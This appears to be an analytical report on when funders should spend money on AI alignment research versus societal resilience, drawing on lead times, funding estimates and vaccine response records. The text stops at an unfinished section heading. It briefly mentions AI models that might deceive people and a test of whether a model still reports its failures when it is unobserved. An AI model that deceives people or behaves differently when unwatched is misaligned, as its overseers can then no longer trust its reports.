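# When to spend on AI alignment research and when to spend on resilience

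## The choice between spending now and holding money

Philanthropic funders who want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to spend their money as well as what to spend it on. A very capable AI system might pursue goals that nobody intended, or people might use one to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid. Money that stays invested usually grows, but work to reduce these risks takes time to have an effect, and nobody knows how much time is left.

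A funder with $100 million could spend it all this year on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It could instead spend it all this year on resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand or recover from a catastrophe. Or it could invest the money and spend the proceeds some years from now on whichever of the two then looks better. The funder can combine these options, so in practice it has to decide how much to spend on each kind of work this year and how much to keep invested.

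### Terms

One example of alignment research is training a model to report its own failures, then checking whether it still does so when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Storing respirators in a hospital is a resilience measure. They protect staff in an epidemic whether it was started by a laboratory accident, an infected animal or a terrorist with an AI assistant, but they don't make any AI system behave better.

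Not all funders separate alignment from resilience in the same way. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the AI company OpenAI, has a programme called "AI resilience", led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026) names four areas for the programme's first grants: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for critical systems, "AI model safety", and the effects of AI on young people. The model safety area includes alignment science, so some of the Foundation's resilience money is alignment money as this report uses the term.

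In arguing for the broad programme, Zaremba says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now regard alignment as one part of the problem. He told the journalist Alex Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, "There is no way to align fire." The comparison supports funding resilience as well as alignment, but it is a poor reason to fund resilience instead, because fire cannot deceive anyone and Zaremba himself warns in his essay of models that might.

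Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI systems that could do nearly all the work of the world's research laboratories would qualify, because they could fit decades of technical change into a few years. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The two ideas overlap but are not identical.

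The arrival date is when transformative AI appears. Nobody knows it, so a funder has to work with a spread of probabilities, which people in the field call timelines. For example, a funder might put the chance of arrival at 10% by the end of 2028 and 50% by 2034. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It might last months or even days if AI systems take over designing their successors and each generation shortens the wait for the next, but it might last many years if the work has to wait for new chip factories and power stations.

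Lead time is the delay between paying for a measure and its effect. A doctoral place funded in 2027 may produce its main findings in 2031, a lead time of four years. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, those findings will come a year late, and whether they still help will depend on how slow the takeoff is.

### What a dollar achieves at a given date

Suppose the funder holds a dollar today and spends it at some later date t. Three quantities decide how much good it does, and they multiply:

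V(t) = G(t) × P(t) × M(t)

G(t) is how many dollars the original dollar has become by date t, so G is 1 for a dollar spent today. P(t) is the chance that what the funder buys at date t takes effect in time. M(t) is what a marginal dollar spent at date t achieves if it takes effect in time. A marginal dollar is the next dollar added to what other people are already spending.

In a hypothetical case, money held for five years grows by half, while the chance of spending it in time falls from 90% to 60%. Spending now gives 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and waiting gives 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth offsets the lower chance of being in time, so the decision depends only on whether a marginal dollar achieves more today or in five years.

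Investment growth is a reason to wait, but the investments may do badly. The FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety work, drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with the exchange in November 2022. People who had changed jobs expecting its grants then had to compete for much less funding. A donor who waits can also lose interest or change priorities, and the money is then lost to this work.

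One reason to spend now is that the chance of a measure being ready in time can only fall as the funder waits. It falls fastest when the funder thinks transformative AI is close. Measures with long lead times need funding earlier, because they have to be working by the time they are needed. Deadlines also differ, so the same payment date can be early for one measure and too late for another. An alignment technique has to reach developers before they build or release the system that needs it. Respirators have to be in storage before an outbreak, which could come well before transformative AI or some years after it.

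A marginal dollar may achieve more or less later, which can favor either holding money or spending now. It may achieve less because of diminishing returns. Each further dollar spent on the same problem in the same period achieves less than the one before, so a funder who expects other donors to arrive later with far more money has a reason to spend before they do. Some opportunities also expire. In mid-2026, *We need unhobbled donors* argued that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not, and gave the American midterm elections as an example. Those elections took place in November, so later grants cannot affect their results.

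On the other hand, a funder who waits will know more about the systems that pose the danger, and can avoid paying for work on designs that developers have since abandoned. AI systems may also become able to do research cheaply, which is the main argument for saving most of the money now available. Little follows from either consideration alone, because both raise M(t) at the same dates when P(t) is falling.

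### The money available in 2026

The timing of spending mattered less when funders had little money to hold back. One rough estimate puts philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion in 2026, growing about 60% a year. About $1.2 billion of that comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). The funder with $100 million could add about 6% to the 2026 total by spending it all that year.

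Far larger sums are held as shares in AI companies. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $38 billion. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a scenario model published in July, used $78.3 billion for the founders' pool. It used a cautious $10.9 billion for Anthropic's other employees, many of whom have also pledged shares. Nan Ransohoff's estimate, which Chuzeville used to check his totals, assumed $60 billion for the same group. The gap shows how little outsiders know about who has pledged what. The founders' pledges are also not legally binding, and they cover charity of every kind.

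Most of this wealth is hard to spend until its owners can sell their shares. Employees of a private company can usually sell only limited amounts, and only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. Heath noted in June that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market. In one 2026 forecast, the listing comes around December and shareholders are free to sell by June 2027, since insiders normally have to hold their shares for some months after a company goes public. Both dates are guesses, and a fall in the market could delay them.

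The OpenAI Foundation owns the largest single block. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Its stake has probably gained value since the end of 2025, and Chuzeville's model put it at $221.5 billion in July.

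The OpenAI Foundation's timing also depends on when it can turn its shares into cash. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but said that it had not decided when, Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion. But the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, so it is exempt from this rule and under no legal pressure to spend quickly.

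The OpenAI Foundation's commitments are easy to confuse with its actual spending, partly because most of its figures cover several programmes at once. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March 2026, its chair, Bret Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. He said this included early investments toward a $25 billion commitment, announced the previous autumn, to curing diseases and AI resilience. He did not say how the $25 billion would be split between the two or give an end date.

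The only published figure for resilience alone is from June, when Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would announce them soon. By then, according to Heath, the Foundation had put $100 million toward fighting Alzheimer's disease and $250 million toward research on the economic effects of AI. In the autumn, Zaremba's June essay was still the latest news on resilience on the Foundation's home page.

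The Foundation's overall payments have risen quickly. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, when it held its new stake for only about two months. In the eight months to early December 2026 it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. So the Foundation has approved grants worth Taylor's figure ahead of schedule, but has not yet paid out that much. It is unclear how much of the money paid out went to resilience.

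*$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum responding to the March announcement, called the sum far too little for a charity with more than $150 billion. It is about 0.6% of the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025. That is a very low rate of spending for an organisation that may have only a few years to address its chosen problem. But a new charity that has only just hired its programme heads and cannot freely sell its main asset would probably spend slowly anyway, so the low rate is weak evidence that the Foundation has decided to save.

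The company OpenAI is a separate source of money for resilience. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The effort provides AI tools, training and technical help, first to operators of essential services in the United States and later abroad. A philanthropist considering cybersecurity therefore has to ask what the next dollar would add to a programme of that size.

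Coefficient Giving granted $1 billion to GiveWell, which directs donations to cost-effective global health charities. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* interpreted the grant as a sign that expected AI wealth and short timelines were now determining the budgets for bednets and vitamin A. If that interpretation is right, one of the largest funders in the field has already moved some of its spending forward.

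For the funder with $100 million, when other funders give may matter as much as the arrival date. In Chuzeville's base case, yearly funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays level until 2035. He defines AI safety narrowly and counts only $0.22 billion for 2025, so his totals are not comparable with the $1.6 billion estimate for 2026. The jump assumes that the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation can both sell shares from 2028, and Chuzeville calls the result a scenario rather than a forecast. The jump would come sooner if the shares became saleable in mid-2027, and it would be smaller if the founders gave mostly to other causes.

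The founders supply more of the new yearly money than the Foundation, $3.68 billion against $3.17 billion, even though their pool is barely a third as large. In the model, the founders in effect give nearly 5% of their pool to AI safety each year, and the Foundation gives about 1.4%. A modest change in the Foundation's priorities would therefore change the total substantially.

By those numbers, $100 million is about a quarter of all strict AI safety funding in 2027 and about 1.5% in 2028. A funder who believes even a weaker version of the scenario has a reason to spend before the others can sell, when its money is more likely to support work that would otherwise go unfunded. That reason would weaken if the field had too few organisations and grantmakers to absorb the new money at first, because good projects could then still lack funding in 2028 and money held until then would lose less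 of its value.

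## Lead times of alignment research and resilience measures

A funder's loss from waiting depends on the lead times of the measures it could fund and on how likely transformative AI is to arrive in each of the coming years.

### The condition for being in time

Count time in years from today. The funder pays for a measure at time t, the measure has a lead time of L years, and transformative AI arrives at the unknown date T. The measure takes effect at t + L, so it helps only if T is later than that. Its chance of being in time is

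P(t) = P(T > t + L)

This is the factor P(t) in the earlier formula for what a dollar achieves.

Now suppose the funder puts off the payment by d years, which moves the completion date from t + L to t + L + d. If transformative AI arrives before the earlier date, the measure would have been late anyway. If it arrives after the later date, the delay did no harm. The funder loses only the cases in which it arrives between the two, so the delay multiplies the chance of being in time by

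e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the years from t + L to t + L + d

A funder considering a one-year delay to a ten-year project should therefore give much more weight to the hazard rate ten years from now than to next year's.

If the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year, H for a two-year delay is 0.2, and the delay multiplies the chance by e^−0.2 = 0.82. This factor doesn't depend on the lead time, so a one-year project and a six-year project both lose 18% of whatever chance they had.

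The result changes if T is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 8 years ahead. The chance that T is later than x is 1 up to x = 2, then falls linearly, as (8 − x)/6, to 0 at x = 8. The hazard rate rises throughout those six years, because each year without an arrival leaves fewer years in which it can happen. It is about 17% a year at year 2 and 50% a year at year 6.

| Lead time | Constant 10% hazard: pay now | Constant 10% hazard: pay in 2 years | T equally likely from 2 to 8 years: pay now | T equally likely from 2 to 8 years: pay in 2 years |
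|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 years | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 6 years | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

When T lies between 2 and 8 years ahead, the two-year delay reduces the one-year project's chance of finishing in time by a sixth and the four-year project's by half. The six-year project has little chance unless it starts almost immediately. To justify the delay, investment growth and better opportunities together would have to multiply the value of the money by 1.2 for the one-year project and by 2 for the four-year project. With the constant hazard rate, the required multiple is 1.22 for both.

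The order of payments can depend on this too. For example, a funder might be able to afford one project now and another in two years. The projects cost the same and would do equal good if finished in time, but one takes a year and the other takes four. If T is between 2 and 8 years ahead, funding the four-year project first gives an expected 1.5 projects in time (0.67 + 0.83), against 1.33 for the opposite order. With the constant hazard rate, funding the one-year project first is better, with an expected 1.45 projects in time against 1.41. Under that rate, a two-year delay reduces either project's chance of finishing in time by the same proportion, so the one-year project loses more because its chance is higher to begin with.

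Long lead times are therefore a reason to spend early if the hazard rate rises over time, but they may not be otherwise. Some people expect the current growth in computing power either to produce transformative AI soon or to stop for lack of money and electricity. They might put the hazard rate at 20% a year for five years and 2% afterwards. A two-year delay would then cut a one-year project's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives from 0.82 to 0.55, but a five-year project's chance only from 0.37 to 0.35. The five-year project can help only if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the first five years, and after that the hazard rate is so low that a two-year delay adds little risk.

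The more common view among people who work on this seems to be that the hazard rate will rise over the next several years. Ajeya Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, published in February 2026 and recorded in October 2025 according to Wiblin's summary, she said that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. Someone who shares her forecast should expect the hazard rate to climb before the early 2030s, which makes the 2-to-8-year case a better guide than the constant-rate case.

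The true chance of finishing in time can be lower than the formula suggests, because projects overrun and funders take time to decide. When T lies between 2 and 8 years ahead, a four-year project that takes five years has a chance of 0.5 instead of 0.67. The months funders spend deciding also count as part of the delay, even if the project plan omits them.

On the other hand, the formula treats a late measure as worthless, which is too harsh if the takeoff is slow.

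### Waiting for a warning

The funder may be able to do better by waiting for a warning than by committing money to a fixed date. Suppose funders learn at T − W, W years ahead, that the danger is near. A measure with lead time L ≤ W can start at the warning and still be ready in time. If L > W, the measure has to start at least L − W years before the warning. For example, if W is one year, a three-year programme has to begin at least two years before the warning, when the funder has only a spread of probabilities to go on.

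Nobody knows the value of W. Cotra considered a future in which the public learns that AI has taken over most AI research at the leading company. She gave scenarios in which AI far beyond human ability follows six, 12 or 18 months after that discovery, and she also mentioned windows of two and six years. She said that any plan to use the window would need it to last at least six months to a year. If the change took days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice it until it was too late.

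Only part of the window might be useful, because a company with a large lead might keep its strongest systems to itself. Wiblin suggested that outsiders could lose six months or a year of notice that way. Cotra wanted developers to publish their best internal test results at fixed intervals, such as every three months, even if they had no product to release. She doubted that test scores alone would persuade anyone to sound an alarm. She thought a measured speed-up in the companies' own research would be clearer evidence but would come very late.

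Funders also use up some of W while they decide. Cotra said a grant proposal at Open Philanthropy could pass through two, three or sometimes four layers of staff before approval. The process can go much faster in an emergency, and after the FTX Future Fund collapsed, she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, having never made one before. She didn't think the usual process would suit a billion-dollar decision, and Wiblin said he could imagine himself dithering over one for fear of acting on a false alarm. With six months of warning and six weeks of deliberation, a measure has to take effect within about four and a half months of payment.

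Very few complete programmes of research and construction can do that, but some of their final steps can. Vaccines show how large the difference is.

### What the vaccine record measures

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine development against epidemic diseases. CEPI (2022) found that a set of COVID-19 vaccines took between 326 and 706 days to go from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation by a strict regulator or listing by the World Health Organization (WHO). The previous record was almost 1,800 days, for a mumps vaccine licensed in January 1968 after the virus was isolated in March 1963, according to CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days*.

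The same article estimates that a COVID-19 vaccine could have been ready in less than nine months, with no change to the rules for approval, if it had matched the fastest time that any developer achieved at each step. Developing a vaccine much faster than that takes more than good execution. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets a target of 100 days from recognising a new threat to having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture. Meeting the target would not mean that most people had received a dose by day 100.

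The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, found that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas" of diagnostics, treatments and vaccines. Research funding had fallen again, and many candidate products were stuck in early development.

Vaccine preparations could not wait for a one-year warning about AI, even though 326 days and 100 days are both less than a year. Both figures count from when developers identify the pathogen, and developers could not learn which virus somebody was going to release from the news that an AI company had automated its research. A funder can pay beforehand for things that would shorten the response: vaccine designs that developers can adapt to a new virus, factories that can switch products, and hospitals that are ready to run trials. Building all of that takes years, and L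 in the formula should be that time.

### Two Ebola outbreaks

Two Ebola outbreaks within nine months in the Democratic Republic of the Congo show how much the earlier work matters. The authorities declared the first on 4 September 2025 in Bulape, a remote part of Kasaï province. The cause was the Zaire type of the virus, which already had a licensed vaccine, Ervebo. *Three months to halt Ebola* (Kahondwa, 2026) reported that 2,000 doses were already in the capital, Kinshasa, as part of a global stockpile that the vaccine alliance Gavi has funded since 2021.

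By 14 September, ten days after the declaration, health workers were vaccinating people, the Associated Press reported in *Ebola vaccination begins in southern Congo amid latest outbreak* (2025). The first shipment held only 400 doses, but about 45,000 more soon received approval, according to the WHO's *Ebola virus disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. By the end of the outbreak, health workers had vaccinated more than 47,500 people. There were 64 confirmed and probable cases and 45 deaths, and the last patient tested positive on 16 October.

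The other outbreak was of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire type with no approved vaccine. According to the WHO, the DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026, and the WHO declared an international emergency the next day. The work that followed was very fast by past standards. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes how CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, trial sites, manufacturers and regulators within three days of the emergency declaration and funded three vaccine projects within two weeks. In 14 days, the Serum Institute of India made enough of one vaccine's active ingredient for its first trials.

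Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the DRC reported its first case. In the West African epidemic of 2014–16, this took more than twice as long, even though researchers had already started work on vaccines for that virus. Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which was then asking for another $128 million for the programme, so they had a reason to emphasise the value of preparation. Still, the dates support their point that the networks and vaccine designs saved months.

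The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo entered efficacy testing on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026), 199 days after the declaration. By then the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses for trials and wider use, so manufacturing was no longer holding the vaccine back. Researchers still had to find out whether it worked by vaccinating the contacts of infected people and seeing who fell ill.

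| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumps vaccine, 1963–68 | Virus isolated | Licence | Almost 1,800 days | CEPI |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Genetic sequence published | Emergency authorisation or WHO listing | 326 to 706 days | CEPI |
| 100 Days Mission (target) | Threat recognised | Ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture | 100 days | CEPI |
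| Bundibugyo vaccines, 2026 | First case reported in the DRC | First dose in a safety trial | 80 days | Lurie and Kelland |
| Bundibugyo vaccine, 2026 | Outbreak declared | First dose in an efficacy trial | 199 days | CEPI, WHO |
| Zaire-type vaccine, 2025 | Outbreak declared | Vaccination under way | 10 days | Kahondwa, Associated Press |

The outbreaks involved different viruses in different provinces, and the WHO also sent 112 responders and more than 150 tonnes of supplies to Bulape, so it would be wrong to credit the vaccine stockpile with the whole gap between 64 cases and 12,100. The comparison is better evidence that earlier work speeds up a response. Health workers could start vaccinating within ten days in 2025 because researchers had been working on the Zaire vaccine for more than a decade and someone had paid to keep doses in Kinshasa.

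### Research, capacity and deployment

The Ebola dates suggest dividing any resilience measure into three stages. Research establishes what works. Building capacity means making the product, storing or installing it, and training the people who will use it. Deployment means using what is already in place. If the stages follow one another, the lead time is their sum:

L = L(research) + L(capacity) + L(deployment)

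People often think resilience is quick because they count only deployment time and leave out the research and capacity-building that come first. For the Zaire Ebola vaccine, the time still needed for those two steps was close to zero by September 2025, and the lead time L was ten days. For Bundibugyo, CEPI had built much of the capacity but the research was incomplete, and after more than six months doctors still had no vaccine they could use outside a trial.

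Stages can overlap if a funder accepts some waste. The Serum Institute made its 620,000 doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. If the trial fails, those doses will probably be useless, but if it succeeds, vaccination can begin without waiting for doses to be made. A funder who expects little warning should be more willing to take that kind of risk.

Respirators need very little further research. Most of their lead time goes into setting up production lines, securing filter material and building a stock large enough for the people who have to keep working. Hospitals can hand out an existing stock in days, but a buyer who waits for an outbreak has to compete with buyers around the world, as hospitals found in early 2020.

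Air disinfection uses filters or ultraviolet lamps to remove or kill germs in indoor air. Researchers still need to study how safe some newer lamps are and how well they work in ordinary rooms. Contractors also have to install lamps one building at a time, so a country that bought them at the first warning might still have many in storage when the pathogen arrived.

Pathogen monitoring also has to be prepared in advance. A laboratory may be able to sequence a sample within days, but someone must already have set up the collection sites, trained the staff and recorded what normal samples look like. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat listed poor early detection among the persistent failings in the outbreaks of 2025, and found that bird flu in American poultry and cattle had exposed weaknesses in animal disease monitoring.

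Monitoring also deserves early money because it lets every other response start sooner. The time between the first report of cases to the WHO and the declaration of an international emergency was 12 days in the Bundibugyo outbreak and 138 days in the West African epidemic. The 126-day difference is longer than the time allowed by the 100 Days Mission, though some of it reflects how readily officials chose to act as well as how much they could see.

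Emergency software patching comes closest to the popular picture of quick resilience. When the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, issued emergency patches in October 2026, site operators could install them straight away. But to patch quickly, an operator needs to know which software the site runs, have a way to test an update, and employ someone who can install it at short notice. A hospital that has none of these can't put them in place in an afternoon, so a funder who wants fast patching has to pay for them before anyone finds the flaw.

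Deployment can also be slow after the earlier stages are complete. Lurie and Kelland warn that case reporting and contact tracing in the Bundibugyo outbreak were too weak to support an effective vaccine campaign. Even with an approved vaccine, health workers can't vaccinate the contacts of infected people if they can't find those contacts.

Some capacity is lost if nobody maintains it. Respirators age, trained staff leave, and governments close programmes. In 2025 the United States ended Project NextGen, part of its programme for developing medical countermeasures, and closed the centres that its National Institutes of Health had funded to discover antiviral drugs. The secretariat that tracks the 100 Days Mission is due to close in March 2027.

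If a measure lasts only K years, it has to be ready before transformative AI arrives and still be working when it does:

P(t + L < T < t + L + K)

Suppose a stock takes one year to build and lasts for three, and T is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 8 years ahead. A funder who pays now covers years 1 to 4 and has a 0.33 chance of covering the arrival. A funder who pays in two years covers years 3 to 6 and has a 0.5 chance. Delaying a short-lived stock with a short lead time can therefore be worthwhile, even though it lowers the chance that the stock is ready before the arrival. The case for buying now is stronger if the funder can afford to replace the stock when it expires, or if the stock would also help in an ordinary epidemic before then.

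### Lead times in alignment research

Alignment research has a long lead time if it depends on training new researchers, since a doctorate usually takes four to six years. If T is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 8 years from now, a student who starts a five-year doctorate today has a one in two chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and one who starts in two years has a one in six chance. These odds somewhat understate students' chances of contributing in time, because they do useful work before they graduate. An experienced machine-learning engineer might also move into the field within months. How much a funder should spend on bringing people in depends on field-building considerations as well as lead times.

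A method can also take years to get from an idea to a widely used model. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. About four and a half years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained with a version of this method the default in its commercial service. Anthropic published constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on its own criticisms of its answers, in December 2022 and released its first Claude model, trained with the method, in March 2023. This gap was shorter partly because the researchers worked for the company that used the method and had started the work well before they published it.

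Cotra's interview contains two further examples. The first is the use of probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect and shut down dangerous conversations. Cotra had discussed this with Wiblin about two and a half years before the interview, and by October 2025 Wiblin could describe it as fairly standard practice. The idea was older than that first discussion, so its full lead time was longer than two and a half years.

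In the other example, Cotra invited proposals in late 2023 for harder tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The programme gave out $25 million. One of the tests it funded, Cybench, measures how well models can attack computer systems. By October 2025, less than two years after the call for proposals, evaluators were using Cybench in many standard assessments.

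These examples are all successes, whereas many methods never reach a commercial model and so have no lead time to measure. A funder should therefore expect the typical project to do worse than these. Still, the examples show that alignment work has the same three stages as a vaccine. First, researchers have to find a method that works. Then developers need people who understand it, software to run it and enough confidence in it to risk an expensive training run. After that, applying the method to the next model may take only weeks.

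The premise that alignment is slow and resilience is quick therefore compares different stages of work in the two fields. Some alignment work, such as running an existing test on a new model, could wait for a short warning, while some resilience work, such as breeding a crop for a darker climate, would have to start earlier. A funder who ranks proposals by cause will put some of them in the wrong order.

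Outside funders also have less control over the final stage, adoption, in alignment than in resilience. A charity can buy respirators and give them to a hospital, but it can't put its preferred training method into a company's model. Cotra thought that if the companies' own safety plans failed, the most likely reason would be that competition had led the companies to put too little of their AI labour into safety. The time between having an alignment method that works and seeing it used may depend more on a developer's incentives than on anything the funder pays for.

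### What has to start before the warning

Cotra advised asking what AI systems will be relatively bad at when crunch time comes, and doing that work now. She named physical infrastructure, including stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, because it takes a long time to build and AI might not be much help with it then. She expected AI to improve fastest at tasks where success is easy to recognise soon afterwards, such as writing a plausible plan for a respirator factory, rather than at tasks like managing the thousands of people who carry out the plan over a year.

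Her other example was public agreement. Diplomats in the United States and China might one day want a treaty to slow AI development and use AI systems for defence in the meantime. AI might draft good terms in an afternoon, but people would still have to meet, argue and ratify the result. Cotra thought officials would consider such an idea only after years of discussion. This work is cheap compared with a stockpile, and a funder can't speed it up much by spending more at the last moment.

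Her advice means that a long lead time today is a reason to start only if the work will still take longer than W when the warning comes. AI may greatly shorten some research, so a theoretical question that would take people five years isn't necessarily urgent. Cotra pointed out that extra computing power helps only so much even there, because when each insight depends on the last, AI systems working in parallel can't reach the third before one of them has found the second. Physical work involves more unavoidable waiting.

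Robots are the main uncertainty in Cotra's argument. She thought that AI systems able to outperform human experts might be running large amounts of physical machinery within a year or two, and that automated factories would greatly help defend against pandemics. If that happened early enough, a stockpile bought in 2027 would look like a waste of money. But a funder who skipped the stockpile would be relying on robots being able to build factories before anyone used AI to build a weapon. This seems a poor bet, because designing a pathogen takes far less physical machinery than making respirators for a whole country.

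A longer window would also allow funders to leave more measures until after a warning. Cotra said that if a clear warning came, she would vote to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more. If W were ten years, almost everything discussed here could start after the warning. But a funder deciding in 2026 has no good reason to assume that governments and companies will agree to stretch the transition.

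David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, has made a similar case for emergency foods. In August 2026 he commented on Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay that disputes the philosopher Will MacAskill's advice to large donors to hold most of their money for now. MacAskill gave this advice in the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Denkenberger acknowledged that the discussion already covered some projects with long lead times, and he added growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories.

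Smoke from burning cities after a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world for years. Growers would need to know which crops still produce food in cold, dim conditions, and testing a crop takes at least as long as growing it. Researchers can test a hundred varieties at once, but if each round depends on the results of the last, three rounds at one season a year take three years. More money could pay for extra plots and for growth chambers that run in winter, but the plants would not mature much sooner.

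Pilot factories have a different bottleneck. Engineers build a small plant to find out what goes wrong when they make a food in quantity, then use what they learn to design the full-sized ones. A company that skips the pilot may repeat the same fault in every factory it builds. Denkenberger gave no durations for either kind of work, so his comment supports starting early but doesn't show how early.

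He also argued that resilience should be in place well before AGI, because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher as AGI approaches. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2 to 8 years from now, and the dangerous period begins two years before it arrives, a four-year programme of crop trials that starts now has a one in three chance of finishing before the danger begins. The same programme would have no chance of finishing in time if it started two years from now.

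## Research aimed at early or late arrival dates

Researchers will have about two more years to prepare if transformative AI arrives in 2028, and about nineteen, probably with far more money and people, if it arrives in 2045. A funder can't tell which will happen, but it can choose projects that suit one case better than the other. Paying experienced engineers to test the AI systems now in use is mostly a bet on an early arrival, while encouraging school pupils to consider a career in alignment is a bet on a late one.

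In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for work aimed at an early arrival of AI. He accepted that AI was much more likely to arrive late than soon. But only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others can prepare later for a late one. With diminishing returns, a unit of work aimed at the early case may therefore do more good, even though that case is less likely.

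### Why a unit of work is worth 1/x

The size of this effect depends on how fast returns diminish. In a supporting essay, Cotton-Barratt considered problems whose difficulty nobody knows, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumed that a problem has a threshold: researchers solve it once their total effort reaches the threshold, and gain nothing before that. They may not know the threshold even to the nearest power of ten, so he spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten between a lowest plausible value a and a highest plausible value b. The chance that a total effort of x solves the problem is then

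ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

and the chance that one more unit makes the difference is

1 / (x × ln(b/a))

For example, suppose that solving alignment takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold increase in effort within that range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 points if other people will do 100 researcher-years, and about 0.011 points if they will do 1,000. The value of an extra researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will do before they need the solution.

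Alignment consists of many problems, some much harder than others. Cotton-Barratt argued in another essay that returns across a field should also be roughly logarithmic if the problems' difficulties are spread over several powers of ten and the easy problems aren't usually the most valuable.

### A model with a fixed amount of other work

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report compares a case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, by 2035 (S, for "soon"), with one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years, between 2035 and 2085 (L, for "later"). He left out even later arrivals because current work would probably matter less then.

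His simpler model assumes that work done today has no influence on how much work other people do. The value of a unit aimed at S, relative to a unit aimed at L, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case. The relevance term n is how useful today's work is compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived, and it is included because people foresee the future poorly. The total resources that the world will devote to the problem are r, and the ratio of these resources is inverted because a marginal unit is worth 1/r.

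Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at his institute, along with estimates of a fourth, h(L)/h(S), which compares the work already done on the two problems.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total resources, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
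| Work already done, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at an early arrival did about three times as much good as work aimed at a late one, even though his colleagues thought a late arrival was about four and a half times as likely.

### A model in which work attracts more work

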